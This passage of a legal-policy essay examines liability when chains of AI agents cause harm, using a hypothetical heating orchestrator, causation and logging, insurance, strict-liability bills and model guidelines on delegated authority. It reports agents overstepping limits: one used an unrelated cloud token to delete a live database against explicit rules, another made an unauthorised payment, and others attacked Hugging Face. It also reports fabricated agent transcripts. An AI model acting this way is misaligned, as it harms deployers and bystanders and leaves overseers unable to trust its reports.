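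The user bears a small share of the responsibility if the request was innocent, and a large share if they told CreatorBot to get around the access restrictions on a competitor's research portal. No blame falls on CreatorBot or the ScraperBots. Mukherjee and Chang treat the copying as the risk that the developer created, so they do not consider it a superseding cause.

This is a sensible way to organise evidence, but the weights combine causation and fault, which the law treats separately. They are supposed to measure how much each link contributed to the harm, yet purpose, foresight and safeguards are mostly evidence of fault. Suppose the heating orchestrator's developer knew from its tests that the software often misclassified flats, and released it anyway. The developer's arrow would then be heavily weighted. But if the records service had wrongly reported this flat as vacant, even a well-tested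 orchestrator might have made the same mistake, in which case the developer's carelessness would not have caused the loss. Mukherjee and Chang accept that claimants must still prove causation and that the graph only structures the jury's inquiry.

Yao starts from a "stateful interaction log", a timestamped record of the user's inputs, the AI agent's outputs, tool calls and intermediate reasoning, and changes in the system's state. A court would use the log to answer four questions about the harmful step. Did a human set a general goal? Does a recorded chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the AI agent's permissions? Did the agent do something irreversible, legally significant or harmful to others without asking for confirmation?

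Yao applies this to Sebastian Heyneman's unwanted sponsorship at Davos. The AI agent negotiated to reach a goal Heyneman had set, so it was still working on his task. But a general request to arrange meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment. If the software could agree to such a payment without a spending limit or a confirmation step, Yao would place the fault with the developer, the tool provider or the deployer. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the AI agent blanket authority to make contracts.

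In the heating case, the same questions would identify when the orchestrator should have asked somebody, just before it sent the command to close the valve. But they would not show that the employee would have said no, because a log records only what happened. Factual cause depends on what would have happened if the orchestrator had asked.

If the developer has kept the exact version of the model and the saved state of the task, experts can rerun the decision with one thing changed, which they can't do with a human witness. A log of messages alone isn't enough for this test. Suppose a subagent had found an email from the tenant that never reached the orchestrator. The experts run the decision 1,000 times without the email, and the orchestrator leaves the heat on in 20 of them. In another 1,000 runs with the email, it leaves the heat on in 940. That would be strong evidence that losing the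 email affected the decision.

Courts should also be careful about relying on what AI agents write in their own logs, since some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained fabricated material. A model's written reasoning also may not accurately describe what produced its answer. Records that the surrounding system makes automatically, such as the time a valve closed, are safer evidence.

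### Who has the logs

The company most likely to be liable often controls the best evidence. Yao recognises this conflict of interest and recommends storing logs in a form that shows any tampering.

Outsiders can find it hard to get such logs by asking. In August 2026, Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic for logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In September he complained that the company had not released them and had not fully answered most of his questions. After the Hugging Face attack, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to Axios. A tenant who sues can ask the court to order disclosure, but must first know enough to name the right companies and describe a plausible claim. By then, routine deletion may have erased some of the logs.

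Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said at an event in September that when companies had claimed an AI system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what somebody had told it to do (reported in Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). The Hugging Face transcripts do not fit that description well, since nobody had told the agents to attack another company. But Ferguson's remark shows why a company might prefer to have no audit trail.

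Yao suggests that courts could assume that missing logs would have hurt the company responsible for keeping them, or make that company disprove the claim. In US federal courts today, however, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to a company only if it meant to keep them from the other side. This rule doesn't cover logs that the company never made.

Yao also proposes treating poor logging as evidence of a design defect. This proposal has a causation problem, because the missing log did not cause the pipes to burst. It did make the claim harder to prove, which is a good reason to shift the burden of proof.

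### When the claimant cannot tell which company did it

Sometimes the accident itself is enough evidence of fault. Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data. That works well when one company is responsible for the car. When several companies' software is involved, a court might infer from a frozen flat that something went wrong in the software, but it couldn't tell which company was at fault.

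California's Supreme Court dealt with a simple version of this problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired their shotguns towards a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from, so the chance was one in two for each. The court held both men liable unless one could prove he had not caused the injury. It thought an innocent man should not go uncompensated because two careless men had made it impossible to tell which one had hurt him.

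The rule shifts the burden of proving causation, but the tenant must still prove that each company was careless. Suppose the supplier of the occupancy records had let them go months out of date, and the orchestrator's developer had released software that treated missing data as proof that a flat was empty. If either failing could have produced the mistake, the tenant can rely on *Summers*. If the supplier had been careful, it would be as if only one hunter had fired carelessly and Summers could not say which. The rule would not apply, and the tenant would have to find other evidence against the developer.

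The tenant may not need the rule. In *Summers*, one shot caused the eye injury and the other was irrelevant to it. In a chain of AI agents, several failings often have to combine to cause harm. Here, the damage required both the orchestrator's mistake and the subagent's lack of a minimum temperature. Each was a factual cause of the whole loss, so the tenant can sue both developers without working out which failing was the real cause.

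*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) goes further than *Summers*. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had hurt him. California's Supreme Court let him rely on res ipsa loquitur against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him, which left them to explain what had happened. The tenant knows almost as little as that patient did. But the hospital staff had been in the room, while a subagent's developer may know no more than the tenant about what was in an orchestrator's memory. Courts have also been reluctant to apply *Ybarra* outside medicine. Srinivasan's presumption against the orchestrator's developer would give the tenant similar help by statute and put the burden on a company that could have kept records.

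### Dividing the $100,000

Suppose the tenant proves a case against three companies. The manager required no confirmation, the orchestrator's developer released software that treated missing data as proof of an empty flat, and the subagent's developer left out frost protection. The jury attributes 50 percent of the fault to the manager, 30 percent to the orchestrator's developer and 20 percent to the subagent's developer. Jurors have no formula for setting these figures, but they usually consider how bad each defendant's conduct was and how closely it was connected to the harm.

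The subagent's developer is insolvent and pays nothing. State law determines who bears its $20,000 share. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the tenant loses that money. Under joint and several liability, the tenant may collect the whole loss from any defendant, and the solvent ones then divide the shortfall.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
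| Manager (50 percent) | $50,000 | $62,500 |
| Orchestrator's developer (30 percent) | $30,000 | $37,500 |
| Subagent's developer (20 percent, insolvent) | $0 | $0 |
| Tenant receives | $80,000 | $100,000 |

The right-hand column is based on the assumption that the two solvent companies share the $20,000 shortfall in proportion to their fault. The manager bears 50/80 of it, or $12,500, and the developer bears 30/80, or $7,500. In practice, the tenant might collect all $100,000 from the manager, which would then have to claim $37,500 from the developer. If the developer were also insolvent, the manager would bear the entire loss despite being only half at fault.

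Many states mix the two rules. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as damaged belongings and medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $25,000 of the tenant's $40,000 injury claim was for pain, the tenant would lose the insolvent company's 20 percent share of that sum, $5,000, and receive $95,000. In Texas, a defendant is generally jointly liable only if its share of responsibility exceeds 50 percent. The manager would owe $50,000 if the jury put its share at exactly 50 percent, but could owe the full $100,000 at 51 percent.

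Several liability makes the tenant, who had no fault at all, bear the share of a company that can't pay. That answers the usual objection to joint and several liability, which is that it makes a solvent company pay for somebody else's fault. Joint liability also gives the manager a reason to care which providers are used when AI agents choose their own subagents. Under several liability, the manager owes $50,000 whether the subagent's provider is well insured or nearly bankrupt, so it has little reason to care which one the orchestrator uses. Under joint liability, a bankrupt provider costs the manager an extra $12,500. The manager might then tell the orchestrator to deal only with providers that can show proof of insurance, which software could check in seconds if providers published that proof in a reliable form.

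### What contracts can and cannot change

The jury's percentages may not determine who finally pays, because the companies in the chain can shift the loss among themselves by contract. In a disclaimer, a seller refuses to promise something, such as error-free software. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. In an indemnity, one party agrees to cover another's losses, including what the other must pay outsiders.

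These terms bind only the people and companies that agreed to them. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, for example, are an agreement between Anthropic and a school or other educational customer. A cyclist injured because a school's AI agent sent a bus down the wrong street would not have agreed to them. The tenant in the heating case has signed a lease, but California law invalidates any term in a residential lease that waives the landlord's legal duty of care.

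A cap can still greatly reduce what the manager recovers from the developer. Suppose the manager pays $12,000 a year for the orchestrator, and the contract caps the developer's liability to the manager at one year's fees. If joint liability applies, the tenant collects $100,000 from the manager, and the cap covers claims of this kind, the manager can recover only $12,000 of its $37,500 claim and ends up paying $88,000.

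If the tenant collects from the developer instead, the cap has no effect. The developer pays $100,000, recovers $62,500 from the manager and bears the remaining $37,500. The tenant receives the same amount either way, but the choice shifts $25,500 of the loss from one company to the other.

An indemnity could shift even more of the loss. If the manager had agreed to cover any claim arising from its use of the orchestrator, the developer might pass on its entire share, leaving the manager to pay the full $100,000. Many courts let a company shift the cost of its own carelessness this way only if the wording is clear. AI companies also give their customers indemnities, but these mainly apply to copyright claims and would not cover burst pipes.

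The manager may have no contract with the subagent's provider, or only terms that the orchestrator accepted during the task. Whether those terms bind the manager depends on the orchestrator's authority to accept them. Anthropic told prospective investors that it is uncertain when, if ever, an AI agent's action binds the person or organisation that deployed it, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

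*Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI agents can have deep access to a customer's systems and work for days at a time. They might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic said the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against the resulting claims. It also said the law has not settled whether an AI agent's actions are a product, a service or something else.

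Companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of before selling shares, since investors may sue over one they left out. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing. The disclosure is therefore not an admission that Anthropic would lose such a case, though it suggests that its lawyers do not expect its contracts to deal with every claim.

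### When the deployer is the victim

Caps matter most when the injured party has agreed to them. In late April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Brinsa, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential failed. While looking for a workaround, it found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file.

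The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The backups were stored close enough to be lost too. The deletion took about nine seconds, and neither the agent nor the cloud platform asked for confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent afterwards listed the ones it had broken.

The agent's widely reported confession would be of limited use in court because a model produced it after the event and the company that built the agent did not write it. The token, its permissions and the cloud provider's record of the deletion would be much better evidence.

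PocketOS could argue that the coding agent should not have used a credential from an unrelated file, and that the cloud platform should have required a second step before deleting live data. The companies behind them could answer that PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could find it and kept its backups too close to the original. If the loss was $200,000 and a jury found PocketOS 40 percent at fault, its claim would fall to $120,000 in most states. If the only solvent defendant was a supplier whose contract capped damages at one year's fees of $5,000, PocketOS might recover only $5,000.

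PocketOS would also have difficulty avoiding the contract by suing in negligence, because lost data and lost business are mostly financial losses. The car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS were not parties to its contracts with suppliers, so the caps in those contracts did not bind them, but they might recover nothing in negligence for the same reason. Their best claim would probably be under their own contracts with PocketOS, which may also cap liability.

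### Insurance

A building manager normally has general liability insurance, which pays when the business accidentally injures somebody or damages their property. Burst pipes are a routine claim. Since January 2026, however, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, published by the insurance data company Verisk, to these policies. If the manager's policy had such an exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay, arguing that the damage arose from the orchestrator's decision. The manager would reply that the pipes burst because the water in them froze, which is common in winter. The result would depend on how broadly a court read the exclusion.

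Some insurers are selling the missing cover separately. Yao cites HSB, part of the reinsurance group Munich Re, which announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. He suggests that insurers could charge less for AI agents that keep good logs and ask before taking risky steps. That would give deployers a reason to choose safer products even if they never read a court decision. It works only if insurers can tell which products are safer, and they still have few claims to learn from.

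A bigger difficulty is that many AI agents run on the same model. Suppose one insurer covers all 150 of the orchestrator's customers. On the figures used for product liability, it can expect seven or eight claims a year, each for $100,000. If the losses are independent, it will seldom face more than 15. But if a faulty update makes every orchestrator misread its records during the same frost, all 150 customers could have a loss in one week, for a total of $15 million. An insurer that had set aside money for 15 claims could not pay them all.

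Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on 26 October, described the same problem on a much larger scale. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company said that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. Injured people would then have to rely on the liable companies' own money and bear any loss it didn't cover.

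## Strict liability and other rules proposed for AI agents

If everyone in the heating case took reasonable care and no product was defective, the tenant bears the whole $100,000 loss. Most people who propose new rules for AI agents consider that a flaw in the law. Others think existing law is adequate, and the Trump administration has sided with them.

### The case for existing law

Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that AI agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume, and that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That is usually the developer, which chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread their cost through its prices. But Herbosch would hold users more responsible the better they can understand the risk. For example, a doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate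 and still follows it blindly should be held responsible for the result. Herbosch thinks negligence and product liability can mostly divide responsibility in this way.

Herbosch wants some adjustments. One comes from medical malpractice, where some courts award damages for a lost chance of recovery. Suppose better testing would have had a 40 percent chance of preventing the orchestrator's mistake. Under the ordinary rule, the tenant gets nothing because the chance must be above 50 percent. With damages for a lost chance, the tenant would get 40 percent of $100,000, or $40,000.

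The other adjustment would make developers strictly liable for poor training data, as manufacturers are for manufacturing defects. This is a large change for an argument that defends existing law, because claimants could blame many of a model's mistakes on its training data. Herbosch limits the argument to current AI agents and accepts that more capable ones may need deeper reform.

The argument applies less well to a subagent that the orchestrator finds during the task. The doctor chose the tool and can learn its error rate, but the building manager can't do that for such a subagent. By Herbosch's test, responsibility for it should move from the manager towards the developers.

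Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. On 9 October, a White House task force warned AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force did not specify the consequences for companies that fail to do so.

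Taken literally, Bessent's statement describes strict liability, which existing law mostly does not impose on AI developers. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it under current law if they see AI as socially useful. A federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum also favours narrower liability. It says that developers should not be held responsible for other people's misuse of their tools and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability.

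Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", Stanciuc reports. The false notice that led the tenant to go to a hotel is close to an example.

### Weil's proposal

Weil is a leading advocate of strict liability for developers. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing AI to blasting and keeping a tiger. Someone hit by rubble from a neighbour's dynamite can recover damages without proving that the neighbour was careless.

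Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless himself. Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

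The Institute's commentary treats electricity supply as a common activity even where one company serves a whole town, because the wires run to nearly every building. AI agents are becoming common in the same way, even though only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A heating orchestrator is also a poor candidate for strict liability because burst pipes are not the kind of danger that led courts to single out dynamite. Weil's argument is much better suited to a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, and it may not help the tenant.

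No company could pay for the worst harms. According to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026), Weil proposes requiring insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities and using punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

As a rough example, suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $1 billion, but after the catastrophe there might be no developer left to sue. If the flaw is likely to cause ten smaller accidents first, punitive damages of $100 million for each would make the developer pay the expected cost in advance.

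If the frozen flat were one of those accidents, the award would be 1,000 times the tenant's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. Weil accepts that liability after the event has limits, and *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considers what other policies would be needed to fill the gaps.

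Strict liability would also leave part of the tracing problem unsolved. The tenant would not have to show that the orchestrator's developer was careless, but would still have to show that the orchestrator, rather than the occupancy records or the subagent, caused the loss.

### Bills for and against

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would apply strict liability to companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This template has no force unless a state legislature passes it. A developer would have to pay if its model caused at least 100 deaths, substantial injuries to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Claimants would not need to prove carelessness or a defect.

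Under the bill, harm from all of a developer's models over twelve months also counts toward these totals, so 500 tenants seriously injured in 500 unrelated accidents could meet the threshold. Reaching the property total would take 16,667 frozen flats in a year, at $60,000 of belongings per flat. One tenant's claim could therefore depend on how many other people the same developer's models had harmed, which the tenant could not easily find out.

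The ARCH Act exempts deployers and companies that "orchestrate" somebody else's model in a product, although they remain liable under other laws. If the heating orchestrator ran on another company's model, only the model's developer could be liable under the Act. The Act would make all developers in a model's "chain of development" jointly liable. That chain consists of the companies that trained, modified or released the model or its predecessors. Two unrelated models that exchange messages during a task do not obviously belong to the same chain, so it is unclear whether the developers of an orchestrator's model and a subagent's model would be jointly liable for a harm they both helped to cause.

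A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) covers defective models and would probably help the tenant more. It would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each one's share based on its contribution to the harm.

US Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties, such as the tenant, to sue. Targeted News Service describes the text as a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Trahan does not appear to have introduced the bill by early December.

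The draft Act is aimed at developers whose AI agents cause harm. When an orchestrator gives a bad instruction and another company's subagent follows it, each developer can argue that the other's agent caused the harm. The Act would need a rule for that dispute, such as Srinivasan's presumption against the orchestrator's developer.

Other bills would protect developers. In April 2026, OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444, which would shield a developer from liability for harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), written while the bill was pending). That threshold is close to the ARCH Act's, so a careful developer could be fully liable in one state for a disaster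 that it would be immune from liability for in another.

A draft US House bill from June would stop states from "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If Congress passed it, developers would surely argue that it blocked laws like the ARCH Act.

A study published by the European Parliament in July 2025 called for a dedicated strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems, Inside Privacy reports, but the EU has not adopted one.

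### Who would use AI agents less, and who would take less care

An economic argument for strict liability is that it discourages activities that do more harm than good. Suppose that each year the orchestrator saves the manager $4,000 in heating but causes tenants an expected loss of $5,000, which no reasonable precaution could reduce. Under negligence law, the manager keeps the $4,000 and pays nothing. If the developer were strictly liable, it would have to add about $5,000 to the price, and the manager would stop using the product.

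Strict liability can also discourage products that do far more good than harm. Suppose a general-purpose model brings the public $10 million in benefits, earns its developer $2 million and causes $3 million in harm that no reasonable care could prevent. Strict liability would turn the developer's profit into a $1 million loss, so it might withhold a model that would leave the public $7 million better off. Ramakrishnan illustrates this concern with the example of the coding lesson, and Herbosch shares it.

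One reply is that many businesses benefit people who never pay them, and courts don't excuse those businesses from paying for harm for that reason. Governments can subsidise valuable research without making accident victims finance it. But a subsidy can replace the lost incentive only if a government provides one, and the objection is still a good reason to limit strict liability to the most dangerous uses.

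Kevin Frazier, another law scholar, has argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) responds that blocking state laws would leave a regulatory vacuum. The ARCH Act also avoids part of the problem, because few small companies can afford to train a model large enough to fall under it.

Deployers could become careless if developers always paid for the losses. Suppose the developer adds $5,000 to every customer's price. A manager who prevents the losses by spending $2,000 on telephoning tenants still pays the full price, and so has no financial reason to make the calls. The developer could offer a discount to customers whose logs show that they telephone, or build the confirmation step into the product. It could also sue a careless deployer for a share of the loss, if the law allows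 it.

The ARCH Act makes that last remedy difficult. It invalidates any contract that requires a deployer to cover a developer's liability under the Act, and it provides for contribution only from other developers. This protects small firms from unfair terms but could leave a developer paying for harm caused by a reckless deployer. Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that deployers should share it when their choices contribute to harm. That seems a better rule for orchestration, where the permissions a deployer sets can determine which subagents the software reaches.

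Strict liability for developers also depends on having a developer to sue. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer may have no contact with the company that trained it. Under the ARCH Act, a company that releases a model for download would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm in the five years after release. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* says that the AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits. Neither rule would help much against a foreign company that ignored an American judgment and had no property in the United States.

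### A wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule but make it easier to use. Besides the malfunction rule, which lets a claimant reach a jury without separate proof of carelessness, he proposes a wider duty of care that would require developers to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. He also considers a stronger version of the malfunction rule, under which the developer would have to prove that it had taken care.

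In the false notice example, the wider duty would let the tenant recover the $4,000 hotel bill from the orchestrator's developer, even though the loss was purely financial, by showing that careless testing had let the software deceive people. The tenant would not have to prove that the developer wanted to deceive anyone, and a careful developer would not be liable.

As with carelessness, the rule is harder to apply when the relevant information is spread across several companies' AI agents, because perhaps none of them did anything resembling a deliberate lie.

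Ramakrishnan does not think liability is enough by itself and wants regulators or neutral experts to examine risks before they cause harm. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), a reply to an earlier article by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, argues that liability should be the main tool because it directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI, the risk that developers impose on other people.

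### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anybody can be held to account for them. The scheme is taken from medieval English animal law, which Farrar describes.

| | Someone can be held to account | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian": New York City's chatbot for small businesses | "Fox": an open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
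| Higher risk | "Pit bull": software that ranks emergency patients | "Wolf": AI agents that earn money and create more AI agents |

Owners must compensate anyone their Pomeranian or pit bull harms, and pit bulls also need closer regulation. The law would mostly tolerate foxes, though someone who released one maliciously or with extreme carelessness could still be liable. Medieval communities killed wolves because nobody could control them.

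The scheme gives more detail on when liability can work than on what a claimant must prove. Under traditional animal law, which was more specific, the keeper of a wild animal was strictly liable for the harm it did, but a dog's owner was strictly liable only after learning that the dog was dangerous. A similar rule for orchestrators would make the manager strictly liable for a second frozen flat but not the first.

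Orchestration also makes agents harder to classify. The heating orchestrator and the building-control subagent each have an owner, so each is a dog. Neither is dangerous on its own, but once they combine without either owner's knowledge, it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. In *Farrar*'s account, the attack on Hugging Face was one version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI owned the agents, and California has sued it over them, so they were closer to escaped pit bulls.

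### AI agents with their own money

The rules of subagency could apply to an orchestrator if it were a legal person, because it could then owe duties, appoint a legal subagent and be responsible for that subagent's mistakes. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots this kind of status, as "electronic persons", but the Commission never proposed it.

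If the law then let the tenant sue only the orchestrator, and the manager had given it a fund of $10,000, $90,000 of the tenant's loss would go unpaid. A compulsory $1 million insurance policy would solve that problem, but a legislature could require the manager to buy the same policy without making software a legal person. It is also hard to say how many legal persons there would be when an orchestrator creates forty subagents and deletes them a minute later.

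A more modest proposal is to give AI agents legal duties without necessarily giving them property. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that this would supply the tort that vicarious liability requires. The manager could then be liable for the orchestrator's breach without anyone pretending that the orchestrator was human. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that AI agents already comply with or violate the law in practice, whatever their legal status. Kolt gives the example of a founder whose team of AI agents collects data, designs a product and writes forecasts for investors. Any of these activities might break the law without the founder knowing.

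The Future of Life Institute's bills would rule out legal personhood for AI, which would stop a company from shifting liability to its software. Giving AI agents legal duties can make the company easier to hold accountable only if the company remains liable when its agents breach them.

### When nobody can find the deployer

Suppose the command to turn off the tenant's heat came from an orchestrator with no connection to the building. The orchestrator found the building-control subagent through the subagent's agent card, and the subagent carried out the command. Nobody knows who was running the orchestrator.

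If the orchestrator ran on its developer's servers, the developer probably has the customer's account and payment details. The tenant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the developer to disclose those details, provided the subagent's records show which developer to ask. If the orchestrator ran on a downloaded model on someone's own computer, the tenant may be unable to find out who ran it.

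Strict liability for developers helps only if the tenant can identify the model. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken recover from several manufacturers in proportion to market share, because the women could not tell which company had made the pills. Those manufacturers had all used the same formula, but AI models differ, so it would be hard to justify charging a developer with 30 percent of the market $30,000 for a mistake its model might never make.

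The tenant's best defendant is the company that let an anonymous stranger control a building's heating. The tenant could sue it under ordinary negligence law for leaving an identity check out of the subagent, or under product liability law on the ground that the subagent was defective without one. The ARCH Act would not affect either claim, and neither Weil's proposal nor legal personhood for AI agents would give the tenant a stronger one in this case.

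### When the deployer has no money

If the building's manager is easy to find but is a company with no assets, which its owner set up to run the orchestrator, the tenant can win a $100,000 judgment and collect nothing.

Courts seldom make the owner pay instead. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. After one of the cabs badly injured a pedestrian, New York's highest court held that minimal insurance and a divided fleet were not enough to make the owner personally liable. Orchestrators make this arrangement cheaper because a company can now do a lot of business without hiring anyone.

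Strict liability for developers is most useful in this case because the tenant could sue the developer instead of the empty company. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar argument about deliberate attacks, where victims go uncompensated if they can sue only small, hostile actors with little money. The institute would hold developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from weapons of mass destruction. That proposal wouldn't cover a frozen flat, and the harm is also far below the ARCH Act's threshold. Of the strict liability bills, the CLAIM Act seems most likely to help the tenant, if its final text covers ordinary accidents. Otherwise the tenant would have to prove that the developer was careless or that its product was defective.

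Compulsory insurance for deployers would also work. The developer could refuse to activate the orchestrator until the manager showed proof of cover. If the expected loss were $5,000 a year, the premium might be $6,000, so an owner who hoped to save $4,000 on heating would have no reason to set up the company.

Some deployers would still be uninsured or impossible to trace. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance, compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Haykel treats quick relief for victims as a separate policy approach, alongside blame and market incentives. If orchestrators ran the heating in 10,000 buildings, each with a 5 percent yearly chance of a $100,000 loss, about 500 losses would occur each year. If 2 percent of those involved a deployer who had no money or could not be found, a similar fund would pay ten claims, or $1 million, which a levy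 of $100 per building would cover. The fund would pay the tenant without anyone having to prove whose software made the mistake, but careful and careless deployers would pay the same levy.

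## Whether the deployer's liability makes the orchestrator's authority derivative

A compensation fund, like a lawsuit, pays the tenant only after the pipes have burst. Before then, the building-control subagent had to decide whether to follow an instruction to turn off the heat. Whether it should have done so depends partly on what authority the orchestrator had. The manager's liability seems relevant because the manager will probably have to pay if the instruction causes harm.

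An argument that connects the two runs as follows:

1. An AI model trusts a business that deploys it more than it trusts an ordinary user, partly because the business accepts responsibility for the use.
2. An orchestrator cannot accept responsibility for anything.
3. The orchestrator's deployer answers for what it does.
4. So the orchestrator's instructions to subagents carry the deployer's authority and no more.

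Authority of this kind is derivative: it exists only because someone else granted it, and it reaches no further than the grant. Subagents would have to ignore an orchestrator that had no authority at all, while a program with authority of its own could order things that no person had agreed to. The conclusion avoids both problems and is nearly right, but the third premise does not support it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

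The first premise closely follows the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution calls a business that builds on Claude an operator. Operators must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and in doing so take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. Claude should treat an operator roughly as it would a fairly trusted employer, and a user as a fairly trusted member of the public. The extra trust mostly means giving operators the benefit of the doubt. Claude should follow an odd instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but should be less accommodating the more harm the instruction could do.

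When one Claude model directs others, the constitution treats the orchestrator as the subagents' operator, their user, or both. The subagents' outputs are information for the orchestrator to consider and do not bind it. The orchestrator therefore gets an operator's position without having accepted any usage policy. Under the four-step argument, this might be acceptable because the orchestrator stands in for a business that did accept one. The constitution also limits the authority an orchestrator can pass on. If an AI agent without authority to approve an action relays an approval, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action, and delegation down a chain of agents cannot expand the authority to approve.

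OpenAI's counterpart, the *Model Spec* (2025), ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers, then those from users. A "developer" is a customer that builds on OpenAI's models, which could be the company that sells the heating orchestrator or a manager that set one up itself. Messages from tools have no authority by default, even if they contain instructions.

OpenAI justified the developers' higher rank by competition rather than accepted responsibility. It gave them broad latitude on the ground that those who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". The first premise therefore describes Anthropic's approach better than OpenAI's.

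On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. He also found a new note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

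The 2025 version already prohibited a model from creating subagents unless its instructions explicitly authorised it. A model that delegated work had to ensure that its subagents, and their subagents in turn, would "operate under the same scope" and obey later changes, including an order to stop. These rules for software make authority derivative regardless of who would be liable.

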